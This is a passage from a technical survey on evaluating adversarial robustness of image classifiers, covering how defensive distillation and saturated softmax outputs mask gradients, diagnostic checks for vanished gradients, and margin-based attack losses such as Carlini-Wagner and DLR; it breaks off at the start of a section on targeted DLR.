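Carlini and Wagner (2017) concluded that defensive distillation adds almost no robustness. Their MNIST figures support this better than their CIFAR-10 ones. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average $\ell_\infty$ perturbation needed to reach a random target class from 0.013 to 0.023, though that is still only about 6/255, inside the usual limit of 8/255. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original defence and named gradient masking as one reason. Their proposed variant keeps the temperature at 1 throughout.

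Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, found that distillation could be broken without a new loss. They trained a network to tell two MNIST digits apart and distilled it at $T = 30$, which made the logits about 15 times larger. FGSM mostly failed with the usual untargeted cross-entropy loss, but succeeded when it took a single step to lower the cross-entropy loss of the wrong class. With two classes, these attacks have the same goal and would take the same step in exact arithmetic, so the difference must come from limited numerical precision. The targeted loss keeps a usable gradient because its derivative with respect to the target's logit, $p_t - 1$, stays close to −1, as it does with Lee and Chandrakasan's remedy.

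This seems to conflict with Carlini and Wagner's results, because their failed cross-entropy attacks were also targeted. The attacks probably failed because the code computed the softmax first and then took the logarithm. In that order, the target's probability underflows to zero before the logarithm is taken, and the program can't compute a useful gradient. Libraries such as PyTorch offer a single operation that combines the two steps and preserves the gradient of −1 with respect to the target's logit.

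Katzir and Elovici call distillation highly effective against untargeted attacks, but this is true only of those that use cross-entropy. Their most useful finding for an evaluator is that distillation's second network was unnecessary. They trained one network at a high temperature, set the temperature to 1, and got about the same accuracy and resistance as with full distillation. An evaluator therefore has reason to suspect saturation in any model whose training ends by removing a divisor from the logits, whether or not the procedure is called distillation.

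### Why rescaling the logits cannot add robustness

Multiplying every logit by the same constant $c > 0$ leaves their order, and so the answer, unchanged:

$$\arg\max_i \; c\,z_i(x) = \arg\max_i \; z_i(x) \quad \text{for every picture } x.$$

Dividing a classifier's logits by a positive constant doesn't change the class it predicts for any picture, so the original and rescaled classifiers have the same adversarial examples and the same true robust accuracy. The scale can only affect how well a particular attack finds those examples. If dividing the logits by 100 lowers the measured robust accuracy, the earlier figure was too high.

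The constant can differ from picture to picture, as long as it is positive. Applying the same strictly increasing function to every logit also preserves their order, so the argument still holds.

Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the classes. Papernot and colleagues gave this as a reason to expect the robustness gained in training to survive the switch to $T = 1$. For the same reason, the switch can't create any robustness. Any robustness gained by training at $T = 100$ would be just as visible with the temperature left at 100, and an attacker is free to leave it there.

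The argument covers only the last step of distillation, because a network trained at $T = 100$ has different weights from one trained at $T = 1$. Two results in Carlini and Wagner's longer study suggest that those weights matter a little. They report, without explaining why, that FGSM still failed on distilled networks after the logits were divided by $T$. They also discuss a version of the pixel attack that uses the logits directly and fails on distilled networks. They say it fails because larger logits magnify a flaw in its rule for choosing pixels. That explanation is incomplete, because the rule multiplies two slopes and checks their signs, so multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change which pixels it chooses. Training at a high temperature must have altered something besides the scale. Even so, the defence fails, since stronger attacks succeeded on every picture.

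### Defences that saturate the output on purpose

Some later defences were designed to make the gradient vanish. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017), Nayebi and Ganguli trained networks with a penalty that pushes the hidden units into the flat parts of their response curves. Even a targeted attack with up to 1,000 iterations failed on most of the images they tried.

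Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained a small network with the same penalty. Its accuracy under FGSM was 96.6%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the pictures, every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, so FGSM returned those pictures unchanged. When they computed the gradients on a copy of the network with less steep response curves and tested the resulting pictures on the original, the original's accuracy fell to 1.7%.

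That network used sigmoid units, which flatten out at 0 and 1, and it saturated in its hidden layers. A loss computed from the logits would also have had zero gradients, because its gradient has to pass back through those layers. A second version, with units that don't flatten out at high values, saturated at the softmax instead. Shrinking the last layer's output was enough to fix this, and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%. Brendel and Bethge didn't have the original code and say they can't be certain that the same attack works on the original networks.

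Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, put the flat curve at the output. They start from Katzir and Elovici's result that distillation leaves targeted attacks a usable gradient. To remove that gradient as well, they pass each logit through a sigmoid or a hyperbolic tangent (tanh) before the softmax. They train with the logits divided by a temperature, 20 on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10, and drop the temperature for testing. With the sigmoid, $\hat z_k = 1/(1+e^{-z_k})$, and the gradient becomes

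$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_k (p_k - o_k)\;\hat z_k (1 - \hat z_k)\;\nabla_x z_k,$$

where $o_k$ is 1 for the class whose loss the attack uses and 0 for the others. Training drives $\hat z_k$ towards 1 for the true class and towards 0 for the rest. The middle factor is then close to zero for every class, whichever one the attacker aims at. If training takes the sigmoid of $z/50$ to 0.95, the logit is about 147, and without the temperature the middle factor is about $10^{-64}$, far below what single precision can store.

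The attacks had the following success rates on CIFAR-10, with $\varepsilon = 6/255$ for the first three and a comparable Euclidean limit for the last.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Distilled | Sigmoid output | Tanh output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, untargeted | 80.58% | 13.85% | 4.04% | 1.70% |
| Iterated FGSM, untargeted | 96.75% | 15.11% | 3.07% | 1.14% |
| Iterated FGSM, targeted | 68.16% | 73.07% | 0.60% | 0.29% |
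| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 100% | 3.08% | 1.75% |

The distilled column confirms Katzir and Elovici's finding on ten classes. The targeted attack succeeded almost five times as often as the untargeted one, even though reaching one chosen wrong class is harder than reaching any wrong class, so the untargeted attack must have been broken.

Tuna and colleagues assume an attacker who knows all the weights but uses the model "as it is". Their Carlini-Wagner attack therefore used differences between the squashed values $\hat z_k$, whose gradients contain the same vanishing factor. The last two columns look much better, and even this attack seems to fail there, but a white-box attacker can read $z$ before the sigmoid. The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so the largest $z_k$ belongs to the same class as the largest $\hat z_k$, apart from ties caused by rounding. A loss based on differences between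 the $z_k$ has no vanishing factor at the output.

Alternatively, the attacker can restore the temperature used in training, when gradients had to pass through the sigmoid for the weights to improve. None of the attacks in the paper used either remedy, so their low success rates are no evidence of robustness. Brendel and Bethge's experiment suggests that the attacks would succeed more often with one of them.

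The problem wouldn't show in the softmax probabilities, because the model looks unsure of every answer even when its gradient is zero. The sigmoid's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the top probability among ten classes can't exceed $e/(e+9) \approx 0.232$. With tanh the limit is about 0.45.

### Ordinary causes

Cross-entropy training tends to enlarge the logits. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, multiplying its last layer by any constant above 1 lowers the loss on all of them. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite scale, and training can keep enlarging the logits for as long as it runs, even though scaling them doesn't change the predicted classes.

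In the simplest case, with two classes and a large margin $m$, the gradient is proportional to $e^{-m}$, so plain gradient descent raises the margin slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the training time. Training ten times longer adds about 2.3. This rate applies to the hardest training pictures, which dominate the loss. Easy pictures can have margins several times larger, because the same weights scale them all. Optimisers such as Adam divide each step by the recent size of the gradient, so margin growth slows much less. A long run on easy data can take many pictures past a margin of 16.6, where the true-class entry of the gradient becomes zero in single precision.

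*Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) provides some indirect evidence of this on harder data, from undefended CIFAR-10 networks trained for 500,000 steps. After 200,000 to 300,000 training steps, the networks regained some resistance to attacks of a few steps, then lost it with further training. Longer attacks brought their accuracy close to 0%. Grefenstette and colleagues don't say what caused the temporary resistance. It could have been a badly rounded gradient, but not a gradient of exactly zero, which would have stopped the longer attacks too.

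Anything that discourages large logits during training reduces the risk of saturation. Weight decay does this by penalising large weights, and label smoothing by training towards probabilities below 1. Adversarial training usually helps too, because the attacked images stay close to the decision boundary and the network continues to learn from them.

The number of classes has only a small direct effect. If all the wrong classes have equal logits, going from two classes to ten raises the margin at which the true-class entry disappears by $\log 9 \approx 2.2$. Two-class tasks are risky mainly because they are often easy, like the ballot classifiers' task of telling filled bubbles from empty ones.

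Low-precision inference can make a model saturate even if the same weights would be safe at higher precision, because the true-class entry of the gradient becomes zero at much smaller margins. Converting the logits to single precision before computing the loss raises the margin at which this happens. It doesn't fully solve the problem for half-precision models, because the gradient still passes back through half-precision layers, which round anything below about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ to zero.

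Judging whether a model is likely to saturate requires looking at its logits, because no fixed rule about datasets or designs can replace this. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, plotted the top logits for correctly classified pictures and found very different distributions for two standard networks trained on the same data, and for different classes within one network. Reported confidence is a poor substitute for the logits. In their example, a network classifies three altered pictures of an arctic fox as a radio with a confidence of 1, although the logits for the three pictures are far apart.

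### Warning signs in a paper

Most of these signs appear in the method section, and the last one in the results:

- The authors trained with a softmax temperature, or another constant that divides the logits, and removed it for testing.
- A sigmoid, tanh or other bounded function sits between the last layer and the softmax.
- The authors cite tiny gradients as evidence that the model is smooth or robust.
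- Untargeted cross-entropy is the only attack loss, or the authors ran a library's attacks without saying which values these treated as logits.
- The training loss is close to zero, nothing limits the size of the logits, and the paper gives confidences but no margins.
- The attack ran in half precision or bfloat16, or the paper doesn't name the number format.
- Weaker attacks beat stronger ones, or accuracy survives an absurdly large $\varepsilon$. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defence with nearly 40% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a limit that lets an attacker turn every picture into the same flat grey. The defence's designers had cited the fall in accuracy up to that point as evidence against gradient masking. The code turned out to be numerically unstable.

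## How to test a model for vanished gradients

A tester can usually find out within minutes whether a cross-entropy attack has a usable gradient. The four checks below are ordered from least to most computation. A histogram of margins takes one forward pass per image, and a count of zero gradients takes one backward pass. The other two checks repeat the whole attack several times.

### Plot the logit margins

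The tester runs the correctly classified test pictures through the network, subtracts the largest wrong-class logit from the true-class logit for each picture, and plots the differences. In single precision, the true-class entry of the gradient rounds to zero when the difference is above 16.6, and every entry does when it is above 103.3 (or above 87.3 on a machine that replaces subnormal numbers with zero). The share of pictures above each threshold gives a fair idea of how much vanished gradients will weaken the attack.

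Yu and Xu plotted the margins of three CIFAR-10 defences:

| Defence | Margins | Cross-entropy gradient in single precision |
|---|---|---|
| Hypersphere embedding | below 1 | accurate |
| TRADES | below 10 | mostly accurate |
| Neural level sets | roughly 5,000 to 25,000 | zero |

All three networks classify the same images into the same ten classes, but the third network's margins are at least 500 times as large as those of the other two.

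If no margin in the histogram exceeds 16.6, single-precision rounding at the softmax isn't a serious problem, but the attack may still fail for other reasons. On the hypersphere embedding network, for example, ordinary cross-entropy overestimated robust accuracy by more than seven points, even though the margins were too small to cause serious rounding.

The histogram also doesn't show whether gradients vanish in the layers before the logits. The network whose hidden layers Brendel and Bethge saturated could have modest margins and still give no gradient. Small margins are similarly misleading for the sigmoid outputs of Tuna and colleagues, since two numbers between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

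It's worth checking that the plotted numbers are logits. If each image's outputs are positive and add to 1, the code is returning probabilities, and the histogram is useless. Log-probabilities are fine, because the differences between them equal the differences between logits.

### Count the zero gradients

Next, the tester computes the cross-entropy gradient at the attack's first step and counts the pictures for which every entry is exactly zero. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) made this the first of six automatic tests, or indicators. A picture fails if its gradient is zero or the computation returns an error. They try ten random pictures before running the attack, and if any picture fails, they stop and repair the attack.

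Pintor and colleagues tried the indicator on defensive distillation, using 100 test images and a distilled network that classifies handwritten digits. With cross-entropy loss, PGD left the network's accuracy at 95%, and Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that sets its own step size, left it at 99%. The indicator flagged both attacks. Accuracy fell to 1% when the researchers changed PGD to use the logits instead of the softmax outputs, and to 0% when they ran APGD with a margin loss.

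A test can miscount vanished gradients because of how its code measures them. Their code uses the gradient's largest absolute entry, which is less prone to underflow than its Euclidean length. Summing the losses in a batch instead of averaging them also reduces the risk of underflow.

If many gradients are zero, computing them again with the Carlini-Wagner loss helps to locate the cause. If the new gradients are non-zero, the softmax is probably the cause. If they are zero too, the problem is inside the network or in a function applied to its output, and changing the loss won't be enough.

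It also helps to record the loss and the gradient's size at every step, as SecML-Torch's tutorial *Defeating Zero Gradients* does for a distilled digit classifier. In the tutorial, 200 steps of PGD with cross-entropy left the accuracy at 100%, and the same attack with a difference of logits as the loss reduced it to 0%. The tutorial uses only three images, which is enough to illustrate the method but too few to measure its effect reliably.

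A count of exact zeros can't detect a gradient that has lost only its true-class entry. A small addition can. The derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits should add up to zero, because the true-class entry is minus the sum of the others. The tester can therefore compute

$$r = \frac{\left|\sum_k \partial\,\mathrm{CE}/\partial z_k\right|}{\sum_{i \ne y} \partial\,\mathrm{CE}/\partial z_i}.$$

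In a sound gradient, $r$ is close to 0. If the true-class entry has rounded to zero and the others have not, $r$ is 1. When the logits in the earlier three-class example are multiplied by 10, the gradient's entries are 0, $2.1\times10^{-9}$ and $9.4\times10^{-14}$, so it would pass the zero count but fail this test.

### Repeat the attack with smaller logits

Rescaling the logits can't change a model's true robustness, so if dividing them lowers the measured robust accuracy, the original figure was too high.

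The usual divisors are 10, 100 and 1,000, which Croce and Hein used to fix a failed attack on the neural level sets network of Atzmon and co-authors. In Croce and Hein's main evaluation, at $\varepsilon = 0.031$, APGD with cross-entropy left this network with 79.67% accuracy, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%.

The margins that Yu and Xu plotted suggest how far each divisor should help:

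| Divisor | Margins after division | Cross-entropy gradient in single precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 to 25,000 | zero |
| 10 | 500 to 2,500 | zero |
| 100 | 50 to 250 | zero for most pictures, true-class entry missing for the rest |
| 1,000 | 5 to 25 | non-zero, but true-class entry missing above 16.6 |

By this measure, even a divisor of 1,000 is a little too small. Dividing by 10,000 would put the margins between 0.5 and 2.5, close to the scale at which Yu and Xu's own attack worked best. A tester who has drawn the histogram can use it to choose the divisor instead of relying on a fixed list.

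A single divisor rarely suits every picture, because a large divisor spreads the attack over all the wrong classes when the margin was already small. The tester should therefore keep the results from every divisor and count a picture as broken if any attack broke it.

If accuracy under attack doesn't change after the logits are divided, that is weaker evidence than a fall. On the hypersphere embedding network, making the logits larger improved the attack, so a test that only divided them would have missed the problem. Dividing the logits also doesn't help when the network is saturated in its hidden layers. If the network has a sigmoid output, the division has to come before the sigmoid.

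Some designers of defences now run this check themselves. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) includes an attack with rescaled logits in its tests for gradient masking.

### Raise epsilon until the attack has to succeed

Every picture within 8/255 of the original is also within 16/255, so an attacker with the larger limit has all the options of one with the smaller. True robust accuracy therefore can't rise as the limit $\varepsilon$ grows. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with $\varepsilon = 1$ can replace the picture with any other, so robust accuracy must be zero unless the classifier gives every picture the same label. If measured robust accuracy rises with $\varepsilon$, or levels off above zero, the attack has failed somewhere.

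Carlini and colleagues' checklist includes several tests that vary $\varepsilon$, the limit on the size of the perturbation. The attack should succeed more often as $\varepsilon$ increases, the model's accuracy should be no better than guessing when $\varepsilon$ is very large, and an attack with no limit should always succeed. They advise extending the plot of accuracy against $\varepsilon$ until accuracy reaches zero. To save computing time, a tester can use binary search to find the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which the attack succeeds on each image.

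The sixth indicator of Pintor and colleagues is an attack on ten pictures with no limit on the size of the perturbation. The test is positive if the attack fails on any of them. With cross-entropy, it failed on all ten for the distilled network. But the test was also positive for six published defences that they tested on 100 pictures each, with between two and ten failures out of ten. On those defences, the results of APGD with cross-entropy and with a margin loss differed by at most five points. A positive test means that the attack is getting stuck, and vanished gradients are only one possible reason.

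Some models with masked gradients pass the unbounded-attack test. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) tested two defences that showed signs of masking, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter. It reports that unbounded PGD failed to reduce accuracy to 0% on the first, but reports no such failure for the second. A very large gap between the results of a one-step attack and AutoAttack indicated masking in both.

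### A full diagnosis: the ballot classifiers

The ballot study by Mahmood and colleagues gives enough detail to trace the diagnosis from the logits to the final accuracy. The networks classify greyscale images of 40 by 50 pixels. Some trained only on 42,679 clearly blank or filled bubbles. Others also trained on 423,703 artificial "swatches", noisy images made to lie near the border between blank and marked. The two smaller convolutional networks, SimpleCNN and ResNet-20, trained with the Adam optimiser and no weight decay, which left little to limit the size of their logits.

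To count zero gradients, Mahmood and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD at $\varepsilon = 0.031$ on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles. They included a linear support vector machine (SVM) for comparison. The last column below comes from a separate experiment, in which they ran APGD with cross-entropy at $\varepsilon = 255/255$, where accuracy should be zero.

| Network | Swatches in training | Zero gradients, marked (of 500) | Zero gradients, blank (of 500) | Zeros as share of all 1,000 | Accuracy at 255/255 |
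|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | no | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN | no | 500 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| ResNet-20 | no | 500 | 500 | 100% | 100% |
| SVM | yes | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN | yes | 498 | 0 | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| ResNet-20 | yes | 23 | 156 | 17.9% | 64.4% |

In the first five rows, the share of images with zero gradients almost exactly matches the lowest accuracy the attack can reach. This is probably because the attack never changes those images and eventually succeeds on all the others. Counting the zero gradients takes one backward pass and would have predicted the attack's final result in these rows.

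The last row doesn't match, but plain PGD on the same network levelled off at 16.6%, which is close to 17.9%. APGD probably did worse because it uses the loss as well as the gradient, while PGD uses only the signs of the gradient. Whenever APGD shortens its step, it returns to the point with the highest loss so far. At margins above 16.6, the loss in single precision is exactly zero, so APGD can't rank the points and keeps going back to the start.

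The counts on the swatches are less consistent. For the SimpleCNN trained without swatches, the number of zeros fell from 500 on marked bubbles to 28 on marked swatches, as expected for images near the border. But for the ResNet-20 trained with swatches, the number of zeros on marked images rose from 23 to 304.

Mahmood and colleagues also print the logits of two marked swatches from a ResNet-20. The first, with logits of 49.218 and −48.582, gave a zero gradient. The second, with 18.516 and −18.059, didn't. The margins are 97.8 and 36.575, so the softmax gives the wrong class probabilities of

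$$\frac{1}{1+e^{97.8}} \approx 3.36\times10^{-43} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{36.575}} \approx 1.31\times10^{-16}.$$

The study prints these as 0 and $1.305207\times10^{-16}$, and attributes the zero to underflow. But $3.36\times10^{-43}$ is about 240 times the smallest positive number in single precision, so standard single-precision arithmetic would have kept it as a subnormal number with roughly eight binary digits. The printed zero therefore implies that the hardware or software replaced subnormal numbers with zero, as some compiler settings do for speed.

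Mahmood and colleagues also suspect TensorFloat-32, a shorter number format that NVIDIA's chips use for convolutions. It may make the logits slightly less precise, but it has the same exponent range as single precision, so it can't explain this zero.

On a machine that keeps subnormal numbers, the first swatch would have a non-zero entry at the softmax. If the loss were averaged over a batch of 500 pictures, that entry would be divided to less than half the smallest positive number the machine can represent, and would round to zero. Zero counts for the same network can therefore differ between machines and batch sizes, so a tester should report the machine and batch size used.

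The second swatch has a margin above 16.6, so the true-class entry of its gradient is zero, even though the swatch looks healthy. This may do little harm here. The two logits are almost equal and opposite, so the remaining half of the gradient tends to keep the right signs.

Something similar probably happened on a much larger scale with the SimpleCNN trained without swatches. On blank bubbles, it gave the wrong class an average probability of about $1.4\times10^{-21}$, equivalent to a margin of 48. None of those 500 bubbles had a zero gradient, but the true-class entry must have rounded to zero for nearly all of them.

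The robust accuracies from APGD are in per cent. The margin loss here is the Carlini-Wagner loss. The DLR loss, a ratio of logit differences, reduces to it when there are only two classes.

| Network | Swatches in training | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | no | cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-20 | no | margin | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 92.1 | 50.0 | 0 |
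| ResNet-20 | yes | cross-entropy | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| ResNet-20 | yes | margin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | no | cross-entropy | 98.4 | 13.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | no | margin | 98.4 | 13.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | yes | cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 49.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 45.3 |
| VGG-16 | yes | margin | 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |

For the ResNet-20 trained with swatches, accuracy under cross-entropy nearly quadruples as $\varepsilon$ grows from 4/255 to 16/255. This rise alone is enough to reject the result. Plain PGD gave the same 16.6% at every limit, so a tester would notice the failure only because accuracy never reaches zero.

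VGG-16, a larger convolutional network, shows why the test has to continue up to a perturbation size of 255/255. When the network is trained with swatches, its accuracy under cross-entropy falls to 0% at 64/255 and then climbs back to 45.3% at 255/255. Cross-entropy was as strong as the margin loss up to 64/255, so a tester who stopped there would have seen nothing wrong. The right standard for the final accuracy is 0%, because 45.3% would pass a test that only required it to be no better than guessing, which gives 50% with two classes.

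Every bubble gave the ResNet-20 trained without swatches a zero gradient, which broke the cross-entropy attack. But the margin loss also found no adversarial examples at 4/255 and 8/255 (the first two rows), so the cross-entropy attack's figures there may still have been right. Comparing the two losses at 8/255 alone would therefore not have revealed the problem.

One result in the study is hard to explain. On this network, FGSM, the one-step attack, brought accuracy to 0% at 255/255, while PGD, APGD and a third iterated attack all left it at 100%. Carlini and colleagues treat it as a sign of a faulty attack when a one-step attack beats an iterated one, and the iterated attacks were faulty here. But FGSM returns the picture unchanged when the gradient is zero, so it should also have left accuracy at 100%. Its figures nearly match those of APGD with the margin loss at every $\varepsilon$,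 so the FGSM run may have used a loss other than the cross-entropy named in the table.

### Checks that a frozen attack passes

Several standard checks test whether an attack has converged, but an attack that never moves also appears converged. For example, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds on more images. If the gradient is zero, the extra steps change nothing, and the attack passes the check without having worked. So passing this check is not sufficient for a sound evaluation, and Carlini and colleagues warn that the items on their checklist are neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

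Two of the indicators proposed by Pintor and colleagues can miss vanished gradients because they flag only values that are too high. One measures how much of the attack's total progress came in its last ten steps, with a threshold of 1%. The other measures how much the loss varies among 100 random points very close to the picture, with a threshold of 10%. The distilled network scored exactly zero on both, the best possible score, while an ordinary undefended network scored about 2% on the second. A score of exactly zero ought to make a tester suspicious. Pintor and colleagues run their zero-gradient check first, which catches this problem. They also caution that a model can pass all six indicators and still fail against a stronger attack.

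A loss curve stuck at zero is good evidence of a frozen attack, but a smoothly rising curve is little evidence of how robust the network is. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded the path of PGD on 3,000 pictures of clothing for each of several networks. Adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies had much the same average loss curves and agreement between successive gradients. The step at which each picture was first misclassified distinguished these networks better.

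Some tools now run such checks automatically. Pintor and colleagues note that AutoAttack prints a warning when it encounters zero gradients, and that RobustBench flags a model if a gradient-free attack beats the gradient-based ones. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes an open-source tool that screens a model for gradient masking before running compute-intensive attacks. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged did have masked gradients. Few of its flags were therefore false alarms, but the figure doesn't measure how many masked models the tool missed.

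One of its two screening measures is a stationarity condition. In its usual form, this is the largest improvement that the gradient promises anywhere in the permitted region:

$$\max_{x'} \; (x' - x^t) \cdot \nabla_x L(x^t, y).$$

A value near zero normally means that the attack has converged. The value is also zero whenever the gradient is zero, so a tool that uses this measure needs a separate test for zero gradients.

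### What a non-zero but useless gradient can pass

A gradient can be non-zero and still lead nowhere, either because rounding has removed its true-class entry or because its direction is poor even in exact arithmetic. The four checks handle these cases very differently:

| Check | Gradient exactly zero at the softmax | Only the true-class entry missing | Accurate gradient, poor direction |
|---|---|---|---|
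| Margin histogram | detects | detects | misses |
| Zero-gradient count | detects | misses | misses |
| Attack with divided logits | detects if the divisor is large enough | detects if it changes the result | usually misses |
| Accuracy as $\varepsilon$ grows | detects | may miss | may miss |

The middle column is the reason to mark 16.6 on the histogram as well as 103.3. The blank bubbles had no zero gradients, and the attack seems to have succeeded on all of them once $\varepsilon$ was large enough, so they would have passed two of the four checks.

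None of the four tests reliably catches the kind of failure in the last column. Feature Scatter appears to have passed even the unlimited attack. To catch this failure, a tester has to attack the model again with a different loss.

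## Choosing a loss based on the logit margin

A second attack is only useful if its loss doesn't have the same weakness as the first attack's loss. Some losses compare the logits directly, without computing a softmax. Others keep the cross-entropy but rescale the logits so the softmax can't saturate.

### The Carlini-Wagner loss

The simplest choice is minus the logit margin. With $r$ for the runner-up class,

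$$\mathrm{CW} = -z_y + \max_{i\ne y} z_i, \qquad \nabla_x \mathrm{CW} = \nabla_x (z_r - z_y).$$

The margin loss is the largest wrong-class logit minus the true class's logit, so it is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded. Its derivative is 1 with respect to the largest wrong-class logit, −1 with respect to the true class's logit and 0 with respect to the others, regardless of the margin's size. High confidence therefore doesn't shrink the gradient at the logits, although the gradient at the input can still be small for reasons inside the network, such as two terms that nearly cancel.

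The code is short but easy to get wrong. SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.optimization.losses* sets the true class's logit to minus infinity before it takes the maximum. If the logit is set to zero instead, the maximum will be zero whenever all the wrong classes have negative logits.

Adding a constant to every logit leaves the Carlini-Wagner loss unchanged, but multiplying every logit by $c$ multiplies the loss and its gradient by $c$. Croce and Hein therefore warn that extreme rescaling of the logits could in principle mask the gradient. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) describe this scale dependence as a cause of severe failures on models with exceptionally large logits.

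For attacks that step by the sign of the gradient, there is little to worry about. A positive factor doesn't change any signs, so PGD takes the same steps. APGD also looks at the loss values, but only to see whether the loss rose and which point had the highest loss, and the factor affects neither. Scale can matter in a few other situations:

- The logits overflow. Half precision stops at 65,504.
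- The attack steps by a multiple of the raw gradient.
- The attack adds the loss to a penalty on the size of the perturbation, as Carlini and Wagner's own attack does. The scale then changes the balance between the two, and the attacker has to search for a suitable constant.

The neural level sets network is a good test because its margins range from about 5,000 to 25,000. Croce and Hein attacked it with 100 steps of PGD and five restarts at $\varepsilon = 0.031$. The table gives the robust accuracy in per cent for three step sizes.

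| Step size | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon/10$ | 78.94 | 40.37 | 57.45 |
| $\varepsilon/4$ | 78.94 | 40.28 | 51.99 |
| $2\varepsilon$ | 78.94 | 42.30 | 44.62 |

The Carlini-Wagner loss was the strongest at every step size, ahead of the DLR loss, which doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Schwinn and colleagues tested another network with very large logits, and the Carlini-Wagner loss reduced its accuracy to 0.10%, compared with 19.12% for cross-entropy.

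Croce and Hein found the Carlini-Wagner loss up to 21 points weaker than DLR on other models, and never more than 5 points stronger. They stepped by the sign of the gradient, so the scale of the logits can't explain the 21-point gap. The Carlini-Wagner loss is still the natural choice for two-class models, and a good one for any saturated model.

### The DLR loss

Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss to remove the dependence on scale. If $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge \dots$ are the logits in decreasing order,

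$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Replacing every logit $z_i$ with $c z_i + a$, where $c > 0$, doesn't change the ratio, because $a$ cancels in both differences and $c$ cancels between the numerator and denominator.

For a correctly classified picture, $z_y = z_{(1)}$ and the loss is $-\rho$, where

$$\rho = \frac{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

The second logit lies between the first and the third, so $\rho$ is between 0 and 1 and the loss is between −1 and 0. It reaches 0 when the two largest logits are equal, and −1 when the second and third are equal. Differentiating the numerator and the denominator gives

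$$\nabla_x \mathrm{DLR} = \frac{1}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}\left[\nabla_x z_{(2)} - (1-\rho)\,\nabla_x z_{(1)} - \rho\,\nabla_x z_{(3)}\right].$$

The Carlini-Wagner gradient always lowers the true class's logit with full weight, while the DLR gradient splits that weight between lowering the true class's logit and lowering the third class's. When the true class is far ahead and the next two are close together, $\rho$ is near 1, and the attack mostly widens the gap between the second and third logits. This can raise the loss without moving the image closer to the decision boundary. For example, if the logits are 4, 2 and 1, lowering the third to −2 raises the loss from −0.67 to −0.33, but the margin stays at 2.

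This could explain why DLR needed large steps on the neural level sets network. A small step that separates the second and third classes barely reduces a margin in the thousands. Croce and Hein see the denominator as an advantage because it favours points where the top two logits are close and the third is well below them.

The earlier three-class example, with logits of 4, 2 and 1, shows the effect of scale. Raising one colour value changed these logits at rates of −3, −2 and −4.2, and PGD should raise it. At the original scale, the derivatives of DLR with respect to the three logits are $-1/9$, $1/3$ and $-2/9$, so the derivative with respect to the colour value is

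$$\frac{3}{9} - \frac{2}{3} + \frac{8.4}{9} = 0.6.$$

| Factor on the logits | CW loss | CW derivative | DLR loss | DLR derivative | Step with CW or DLR | Cross-entropy step, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.67 | 0.6 | up | down |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | −0.67 | 0.6 | up | up |
| 10 | −20 | 10 | −0.67 | 0.6 | up | down |
| 100 | −200 | 100 | −0.67 | 0.6 | up | none |

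DLR needs at least three classes because its denominator uses the third-largest logit. Code that doesn't check for this may stop with an obscure indexing error. Substituting the second-largest logit doesn't work, because the loss is then −1 for every correctly classified picture and 1 for every other, so its gradient is zero. Dropping the denominator leaves the Carlini-Wagner loss, which is the right choice for two classes.

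The loss is also constant when the true class has the third-largest logit. The numerator and denominator are then the same difference, so the loss is exactly 1 and its gradient is zero. This rarely matters because the image is already misclassified by then, and an attack normally keeps any adversarial example it finds.

The choice of loss may matter for classifiers with a random component, which can misclassify an image on one run and classify it correctly on the next. The attacker then wants to push the true class's score as low as possible, and maximizing cross-entropy keeps lowering that score even after the image is misclassified. On one such classifier, untargeted APGD left an accuracy of 11.69% with cross-entropy and 15.88% with DLR.

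### The targeted DLR loss

To aim at a chosen wrong class $t$, Croce and Hein use

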